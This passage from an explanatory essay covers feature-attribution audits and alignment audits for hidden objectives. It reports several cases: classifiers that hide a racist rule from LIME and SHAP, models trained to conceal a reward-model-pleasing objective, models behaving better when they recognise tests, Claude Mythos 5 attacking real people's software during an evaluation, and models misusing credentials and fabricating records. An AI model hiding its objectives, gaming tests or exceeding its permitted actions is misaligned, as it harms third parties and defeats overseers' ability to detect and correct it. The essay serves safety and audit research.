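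Explanations also differ between models that make the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8 per cent of these comparisons, and in 8 per cent the two lists shared no features. In some cases sex was among the top three for one type of model but not for the other. The explanations may all be accurate, since the models work differently. But a lender with two equally good models can deploy the one whose explanations look better.

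*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of all the features can be faithful to each model and also stay the same across equally good models that rely on different features. The paper suggests averaging over many models, which means no longer fully ranking the features within a correlated group. Averaging suits a scientist who wants to know what the data support. A refused applicant needs to know about the model used to refuse her, so for her it makes more sense to give up stability across models.

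### Does the explanation depend on the model?

An attribution method should at least give different results for a trained model and a broken one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers, where these methods produce a map of the important pixels. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a new model on data with shuffled labels. This model could memorise the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures.

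Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from another method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed almost the same when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, software that finds outlines without any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the map of a bird still looked like a bird after much of the network was random. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the signs of the scores had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map was about zero.

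A method that fails such a test is a poor basis for any claim about what a model learned. Passing proves much less, because a method that merely scrambled the model's weights into a list of numbers would also pass. Failure is also less clear-cut than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it as a complementary check and reports that maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers were randomised.

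The problem can also occur with tabular data, which credit models use, even though there is no image to mislead the viewer. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer records, reaching 96 per cent accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

### Hiding a racist rule from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both feed altered records to a model, and many of these records don't look like real people's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this. Each classifier uses a detector to pick out records that look real, then applies a discriminatory rule to those and a harmless one to the rest. Real people therefore face discrimination, while the explanation is based mostly on outputs from the harmless rule.

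For COMPAS, the discriminatory rule gave every African American defendant one label and everybody else the other. Before the attack, LIME and SHAP both ranked race as the most important feature. Afterwards, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. The attack on SHAP succeeded for 84 per cent of defendants, but for only 67 per cent when the harmless rule used two irrelevant features.

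Building the classifier to fool SHAP also changed some of its decisions. It matched the racist rule on 91 per cent of COMPAS cases and 75 per cent of cases in a dataset about crime in US communities, whereas the classifier built to fool LIME matched the rule on every test case. A classifier built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. The experiments show that such concealment is feasible, but they don't measure how many companies attempt it.

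*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with near-identical results and tested a fix that multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination resisted the attack until the detector became fairly accurate, and then failed more gradually than LIME alone. But all the detectors in the test were designed for LIME or SHAP. Someone who knew that an auditor used the combination could train a detector for it.

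Counting the racist classifier's decisions by race would have been a much simpler check, and it would have exposed the classifier because the decisions followed race exactly. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, a company can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations and does not inspect the model.

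### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Attributions can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction for the reference data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

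Suppose a model with one feature, income, gives an applicant a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and the average prediction for the reference data is 50 per cent. Completeness requires income's score to be +10 points. Because that score depends only on the difference between her prediction and the average, she can't tell from it whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the prediction.

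Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed rate of correct answers for rising models and specificity the guaranteed rate for falling ones. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all near the applicant's current value.

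The theorem assumes that the model could have come from a rich class, whose members can behave in any way near the applicant and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. It also assumes that the reference data include values outside the range of changes in question. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to plain gradients when the change is small enough. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a particular bank's SHAP scores are misleading.

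Experiments suggest that the worst case also occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to answer both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

The theorem concerns what anyone can infer from one method's scores, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that methods must disagree with one another. It does not affect every use of those scores. For example, American rules for scorecards allow a notice to compare an applicant's points with the average, which is exactly the comparison a complete method makes.

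To find out how a change in the input would affect a model's output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model. In their example, an examiner wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can easily do that many runs if the examiner has access to the model.

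*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a broader negative result that also covers counterfactual explanations. An explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. Two of the five researchers also worked on the paper by Bordt and colleagues, so the result extends that argument more than it independently supports it.

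Their conclusion that such explanations provide no tangible information is too strong. An applicant still learns from a true counterfactual that one specific altered application would have succeeded. That may be all she needs, but she can't generalise from it to other applications. Günther and colleagues propose two ways to address this. The lender can disclose a limit on how complicated or how steep its model is, or guarantee that the explanation holds for a range of similar applicants. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests another fix, which is to score correlated features as a group.

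### Who chooses the explanation?

Even with these repairs, the lender in a dispute still picks the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, a problem Bordt and colleagues raised in 2022. They argue that no fact about the model determines which reasonable choice is correct. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a standard dataset of German credit applicants.

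*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example of how a lender could use this freedom. A 25-year-old who earns €25,000 would get a different decision if he earned €40,000 more and were ten years older. The decision would also change if he were 70 and had his current income. A lender worried about an age discrimination claim would prefer to give him the first explanation.

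An examiner could check an explanation by querying the model, but Bordt and colleagues argue that she would then no longer need the explanation, because she could test the model's decisions directly with her own tests.

The best answer to Bordt and colleagues is that a regulator could take these choices away from the lender by prescribing the method, the settings and the reference data in advance. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what to report, which would at least make the choices visible. Attributions could also help the examiner decide what to test. A model with 300 features has 44,850 feature pairs, too many for her to investigate in detail. If she calculates the scores herself, with reference data she has chosen, they can suggest where to start. Bordt and colleagues could accept much of this, since they acknowledge that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation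 algorithms. Their objection is strongest, and convincing, when the lender offers its explanation as proof.

### What a discrimination claim needs

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan. The lender's model does not use group membership as an input. It approves everyone who lives in the north of the city and refuses everyone in the south. Of the applicants, 800 from group A and 300 from group B live in the north, so the approval rates are 80 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B.

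A refused applicant from group B asks for the Shapley values. The model's output for her is 0, and the average over all applicants is 0.55, so the scores must add up to −0.55. They depend on how the software fills in absent features:

| Feature | Filled in from random applicants | Filled in from applicants who match on the known features |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0 | −0.125 |
| District | −0.55 | −0.425 |

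The lender would submit the first column, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use anyone's group. The applicant would prefer the second, where group gets a negative score because being in group B lowers the expected approval rate from 55 to 30 per cent. Neither column shows the 50-percentage-point gap between the groups, which an examiner can find by counting decisions.

In a paired test, the examiner changes only the group in each application and runs the model again. Here no decision changes, so the model doesn't use group directly. Within each district, the model treats both groups the same, approving everyone in the north and nobody in the south. The gap between the groups therefore comes from district, which is acting as a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership.

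Suppose a second lender uses the same rule but also refuses 100 of the 300 northern applicants from group B because of their group. Its approval rates are 80 and 20 per cent. The paired test changes those 100 decisions. They account for 10 points of the 60-point gap, and district accounts for the other 50. The examiner needs both measurements to separate direct discrimination from the effect of the proxy.

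Which evidence matters more depends on the law. A claim that the lender treated people differently because of their group needs the paired test, or documents showing that the lender chose district for its link with group. A claim based on unequal results needs the approval rates, and evidence about whether district predicts repayment well enough to justify its use. Deleting district from the model may not remove the gap, because income or schooling could carry much of the same information. To find out, the examiner would have to retrain the model without district and recalculate the approval rates.

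All of this depends on representative data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company that chooses which records to publish can fool auditors with a biased sample. The first lender could release the records of 300 approved and 200 refused applicants from each group. Every record would be genuine, but both groups would appear to have an approval rate of 60 per cent. An auditor therefore needs the complete log of decisions, or a sample she has drawn herself.

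Counting real decisions also has an advantage over paired tests when the lender might be cheating. An altered application is artificial, so a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built might detect it and decide without bias, but it can't change the decisions it has already made about real people.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A company that uses a language model to screen applicants can ask the model for its reasons. The answer will be easier to read than any table of scores, but it may not be faithful, meaning it may not report what determined the decision.

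In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the figures are not estimates for current models, but they show that fluent reasoning can omit the deciding factor.

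In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in simulated hiring decisions. They changed the details that signalled a candidate's race or sex and kept the qualifications the same. When the prompt described the employer realistically, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this, so an auditor who read only that reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

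Training may improve such reports. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses counterfactual training to make language models better at reporting whether outside information influenced an answer. In a dispute, though, an examiner can remove the information and run the model again, which doesn't depend on the model's own report.

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, she has to repeat the test. Suppose the model refuses an application in 70 of 100 runs with one name and in 50 of 100 with another. If the name had no effect, a difference that large would occur in only about one in 250 such tests. She can run the test only if the company has kept the original prompt and the same version of the model.

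## What evidence can reveal a hidden objective?

An examiner who suspects that a hiring model penalises certain names knows what to change and what to count, but someone looking for a hidden objective may not know what the model pursues or in which situations the goal would show. A systematic search for undesired objectives or behaviours is called an alignment audit. The evidence it needs, and whether that evidence must come from the model's components, depends on whether the auditor is trying to find a lead, confirm that a component causes a behaviour, or show that the model has no other hidden objective. Many people assume that an audit has to examine components, because a model that conceals its goal can't be relied on to describe it, but component evidence is most useful for confirming a cause.

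### Why good behaviour fits more than one goal

Suppose one chatbot gives whatever answer helps the user most, and another gives whatever answer its grader will score highest. As long as the grader scores the most helpful answer highest, the two chatbots respond identically and no test can tell them apart. They differ only on questions where the grader makes a mistake. If one question in 500 is like this, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 14 per cent chance of containing none of them. Even a sample that contains several may not help if testers use the same grader to mark the answers, because it will mark the wrong ones as right.

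A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then steered the model, which means adding or subtracting a chosen pattern in its activations while it runs. When they subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The clean test result was clearly misleading, but 8 per cent is only a rough estimate of the model's ordinary behaviour, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have had other effects.

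Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

A case from July 2026 shows what behavioural evidence can establish and what its limits are. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers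 asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous failure, and finding it required no component evidence. But it doesn't establish which objective led to the attack. The model may have pursued the task regardless of harm, or its false belief that the setting was simulated may actually have affected its choice. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same scenario. Either better training or a greater ability to recognise tests would explain the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

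### A model built to please its grader

Researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know to test methods for revealing one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.

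The researchers first trained Claude on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and other documents that described these flaws as real. This alone didn't make the model exploit them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, and it also exploited the other five, along with new flaws that they described to it only at test time. The exploits had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly scored them highly. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, which they call RM-sycophancy, and not just 47 separate habits. The evidence for a hidden objective came from the model's behaviour in cases chosen so that different explanations predicted different results.

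At this point the model readily disclosed what it was doing. The researchers then trained it never to give the reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Their access to the model and its data varied, and one team had no training data. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

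By chatting with the model, teams found many quirks, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When one team asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Teams also used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When the opening resembled private notes, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. Some teams searched the model's internal activations.

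Three teams found the objective. Their decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws, after which they could read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. In its summary of the experiment, Anthropic calls this access crucial but warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data.

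### What the successful team's features added

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, and it used a sparse autoencoder. Individual neurons seldom correspond to one recognisable concept, so a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions in the space of activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. A common version learns the directions by minimising

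‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ · Σ |aᵢ|

where the first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

The team entered a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until it found one that responded to documents about reward-model flaws. Marks and colleagues later found such documents just as easily by putting the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning. The team's success therefore gives little reason to think that the audit needed component evidence.

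The sparse autoencoder did better on a different test. Suppose an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about cooking, but also some about reward-model flaws. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and found that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. Semantic search can't provide that evidence because it doesn't intervene in the model.

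Knowing the hidden objective, Marks and colleagues then compared eight auditing techniques, including some that no team had used. One was to have the model write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The researchers had trained it to keep the objective secret only when writing as the assistant, and when writing as the user it sometimes raised the subject that the assistant avoided. In a comment on the study, Marks says that this was only marginally effective and that having the model narrate a story about the assistant worked much better.

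Marks also gives a reason to discount all of these successes somewhat. The training documents explicitly described AI systems that exploit reward models, so the model had the explanation available in words. When the model was given an empty prompt, 2.4 per cent of the texts it generated revealed information about the flaws. Marks expects this rate would have been about zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training. A goal that arose through trial and error might have no documents behind it, which would leave auditors without such convenient evidence.

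### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

Because four teams and one model can't show which tools work in general, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for *AuditBench*. The versions cover 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that only satisfies its tests while presenting it as a real solution.

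The researchers implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and trained the model against confessing in two ways, giving 56 combinations (14 × 2 × 2). They implanted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which it had appeared. To discourage confessions, they either trained the model on answers with the revealing parts removed or used a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions.

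An automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the implanted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
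| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only the model's text. For each, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the auditor the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques succeeded in 34.5 to 35.0 per cent of runs, no better than ordinary chat. The quality of the search evidently mattered more than the technique.

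Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly on the easiest targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

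Sparse autoencoders helped some investigations succeed. One model opposed AI regulation when users discussed specific legislation, and the auditor noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Features about AI governance led the auditor to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. But prefilling and text completion with generated prompts each succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the component tools helped the auditor find this, but having the model write the user's messages revealed it, because the simulated users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

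These results count heavily against the claim that finding a hidden objective requires component evidence. A defender of the claim could reply that the auditor sometimes used the tools badly, which is true. In the model that wrote code to satisfy its tests, for example, features pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think more capable auditors may narrow it.

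In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this difficulty by giving each tool's output to a stronger model and checking whether it improves that model's predictions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. For instance, a model might defy a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and others to cite unrelated factors. The stronger model was given ten of a small model's decisions and one tool's output, and had to predict the small model's other decisions.

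When the model's explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were absent or false, gradient-based attribution to the input fields improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the model's components, gave no reliable benefit. So the tools that helped were forms of input attribution, which people usually associate with explaining a loan refusal.

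Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already has from the input, transcripts and explanations. If the transcripts already reveal the rule, I is zero and the tool can't help. This matters for evaluating commercial auditing tools. A vendor whose tool finds a planted objective should also show that a competent questioner couldn't have found it by asking.

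Behavioural search has also found problems outside such benchmarks. OpenAI gives automated auditors large amounts of computing time to modify tasks and adapt their attempts to a model's responses. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A developer can act on such findings before anyone has worked out the model's objective.

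### From a suspicious feature to a cause

Once an auditor has a lead, component evidence becomes more valuable, provided she doesn't read too much into it. A probe is one of the simplest tools. To build one for deception, a researcher records activations while the model gives deceptive and honest answers, averages each group and subtracts:

v = average(deceptive) − average(honest)

She then scores a new activation h by the dot product v · h. For example, with only two neurons, if the average activation is (0.8, 0.4) for deceptive answers and (0.2, 0.3) for honest ones, subtracting the second from the first gives v = (0.6, 0.1). A new activation of (0.7, 0.5) scores 0.47, which is closer to the deceptive average's score of 0.52 than to the honest average's 0.15.

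The probe's score shows that the activation resembles those in the deceptive examples. If most of those examples came from role-play, the probe may detect fiction rather than deception. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In the toy model from the first section, a probe could read x1 perfectly from unit h1, yet ablating h1 alone doesn't change the output.

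Feature labels can mislead in a similar way. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. A feature labelled "reward-model flaws" might likewise respond to any discussion of AI systems behaving oddly. Different teams have also obtained different sets of features when decomposing the same model.

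Ablation and steering can test whether a feature affects behaviour because they change the model's activations. An auditor who suspects the reward-model feature could ablate it and count how many omelette recipes still contain chocolate. She should also check that chocolate cake recipes still do, since a feature that only encoded chocolate would affect both. As a control, she could ablate other features of similar strength. If the omelette recipes change only when she ablates the suspected feature, she has good evidence that it contributes to the behaviour. She still has to test whether "reward-model feature" is the right label, for example by checking whether the feature also affects behaviours that exploit reward-model flaws unrelated to food.

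A negative result is harder to interpret. If chocolate still appears in the output after the ablation, another component may have taken over, as backup attention heads did in earlier research. The auditor would need to ablate several features together, and she may not know which ones to include.

Steering can also produce false evidence. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to misalignment the models didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. A confession obtained this way needs confirmation from the model's ordinary behaviour.

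### Translating activations into English

A newer method describes a model's activations in sentences instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write the description of an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. Automated auditors with this tool found the root cause of the 2025 model's behaviour more effectively than auditors with other tools, and could find it without the training data that had caused the behaviour. This is the best evidence so far that component evidence can replace access to the training data, at least for that model.

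The descriptions can be false. They often get the theme right but include made-up details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues so check them with other methods. In one check, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the activations and steered the model with it. This worked about half the time.

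*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the describing model is a full language model and can make inferences that go beyond the activation. That model might supply a plausible motive, much as a human reader would. Researchers can verify descriptions of ordinary behaviour, but they can check descriptions of hidden objectives only against objectives they planted themselves.

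The same problem affects evidence about test recognition. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post on the method, reports that the method detected awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. Nobody can compare this figure with the model's actual beliefs. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of this awareness appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often once they made the tests more realistic. The measure therefore seems to track something real, though the percentage may be far off.

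*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports even clearer results on planted objectives. The researchers trained models to pursue objectives such as promoting an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, across two model families, the feature whose label named the planted objective ranked first. But they ranked the features by comparing prompts that brought out the objective with ones that didn't. An auditor could do the same only if they already suspected something like hidden advertising, since otherwise they wouldn't know which prompts to compare.

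### Why a clean saliency map can't clear a model

Input attribution helped in *Pando*, where every prompt contained the factors in the secret rule and their values varied across ten decisions. An auditor who computes a saliency map for one harmless answer has much weaker evidence.

Suppose a model sabotages its work only when logging is off and the task involves safety code. Let t1 be 1 when logging is off, t2 be 1 when the task involves safety code, and let the strength of the sabotage be

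s = b · t1 · t2

where b is zero for a model without the hidden objective. The auditor tests the model on safety code with logging on, so t1 = 0 and t2 = 1. Gradient times input gives t1 a score of 0 × b = 0 and t2 a score of 1 × 0 = 0, whatever the value of b. Occlusion gives the same result. A saboteur and a harmless model therefore have identical scores on this prompt. The raw derivative for t1 would be b, but in a text prompt the sentence that switches logging off isn't there to receive a score.

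A saliency map can accurately show which words affected a model's answer without revealing a goal that influences every answer. If a model gives a correct diagnosis because its goal is to please its grader, the map may highlight the patient's fever and cough, just as it would if the model's goal were to help the patient. To tell the two goals apart, the auditor needs a case in which the grader would prefer a wrong diagnosis.

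### Can anyone show that no hidden objective exists?

Repeated testing can give an upper limit for how often a model misbehaves in situations like the ones tested. If an auditor sees no misbehaviour in n independent runs, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. With 10,000 clean runs, this is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model could still misbehave in up to 3,000 conversations a day on a service that handles ten million similar ones. The limit does not apply to situations the test did not include, or to a model that detected the test.

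A failed audit can lower the probability of a hidden objective, but by less than one might hope. If p is the probability beforehand and s is the audit's chance of finding an objective that exists, then

P(objective | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

Suppose the probability p that a model has a hidden objective is 10 per cent before an audit. An audit that finds nothing would lower p to 4.5 per cent if it had the 58 per cent success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, but only to 8 per cent if it had the 22.2 per cent average success rate on the hardest models. Both figures assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm on a harmless model. *AuditBench* doesn't test this, because all 56 models have an implanted behaviour and the auditor always submits ten guesses.

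Success rates on planted behaviours may also overstate how often audits would find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of extra training. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations, while an objective that emerged gradually might be spread more widely. A natural objective might also lack the documents that made the 2025 model easier to audit. No natural equivalent of *AuditBench* exists to measure the difference, because building one would require a confirmed set of natural hidden objectives.

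In principle, a complete account of a model's mechanisms could rule out a hidden objective without testing the model in every situation. Current methods give far from complete accounts. The descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations they studied, and covered only one layer of each model. Sparse autoencoders also leave gaps, and a hidden objective could depend on what these methods leave out.

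The leading interpretability teams have largely stopped aiming for a complete account of how a model works in the near term. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so auditors who read only its text may miss more.

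Anthropic already uses monitors based on its models' internal activity, but Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes them as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has full access to its models and made many of these tools itself, so an outside auditor with less access should be at least as cautious when they detect no hidden objective.

An auditor can instead make narrower claims that evidence could contradict. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month assessment inside OpenAI in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is taking this approach. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will have access to training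 data, intermediate versions of models, monitoring records and the researchers who know them. Component evidence bears most directly on whether the reasoning would be detectable, while an auditor can answer much of the rest from records of training and use. Apollo also plans to publish the questions it couldn't assess, which readers need to know before treating the absence of a finding as reassurance.

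## How can harmful behaviour be traced to training data?

When tests or an accident show that a model misbehaves, its developer needs to know which training data to change, and anyone harmed may ask who is to blame. Tracing the behaviour to data helps more with fixing the model than with assigning blame, because data can cause a behaviour without anyone being at fault.

An investigator of harmful behaviour usually suspects a group of training examples and wants to know how much it changes the share of harmful answers across many prompts. This is a leave-one-out effect, like the effect of one song on one output, except that the whole group is left out. It is easier to measure than a single song's effect because the investigator can average over thousands of answers, and removing thousands of examples can change the rate by more than the random variation between training runs. She also doesn't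 need to rank individual examples correctly, as a royalty scheme would, if she has identified the right group.

### A word limit that led to harmful answers

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a behaviour that, unlike the unsafe examples in *DATE-LM*, nobody had planted. It arose in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, during preference training, which uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

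Before this stage, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused most of them, but it gave harmful answers 7.63 per cent of the time when the request ended with an innocent formatting instruction. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the work, describes a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model always refused the original request, but complied in 95 per cent of runs when "(no more than 50 words)" was added.

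The dataset contained 378,341 pairs. The institute had collected answers from 20 language models and graded them with GPT-4o. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. Sometimes the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. In one pair, the accepted answer was a medieval-style insult and the rejected one was "I can't assist with that."

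To find such pairs, Xiao and Aranguri first collected 150 requests that drew a harmful answer only after preference training and only with a formatting instruction. From these they built a probe, v, by the same subtraction as for a deception probe: the average activation for the harmful answers minus the average for the earlier model's harmless answers to the same requests. For every training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted answer to get a direction d. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

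score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ · ‖d‖)

The method uses a probe to search a model's training data. It scores each pair by comparing two directions, giving 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The top pairs scored about 0.59 and rewarded compliance, while the bottom ones scored about −0.6 and rewarded refusal.

### Removing 30,000 pairs

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. They compared their probe with LESS (the gradient method) and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after each change, compared with 7.63 per cent for the original data.

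| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Labels swapped on 30,000 | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 | $30 |
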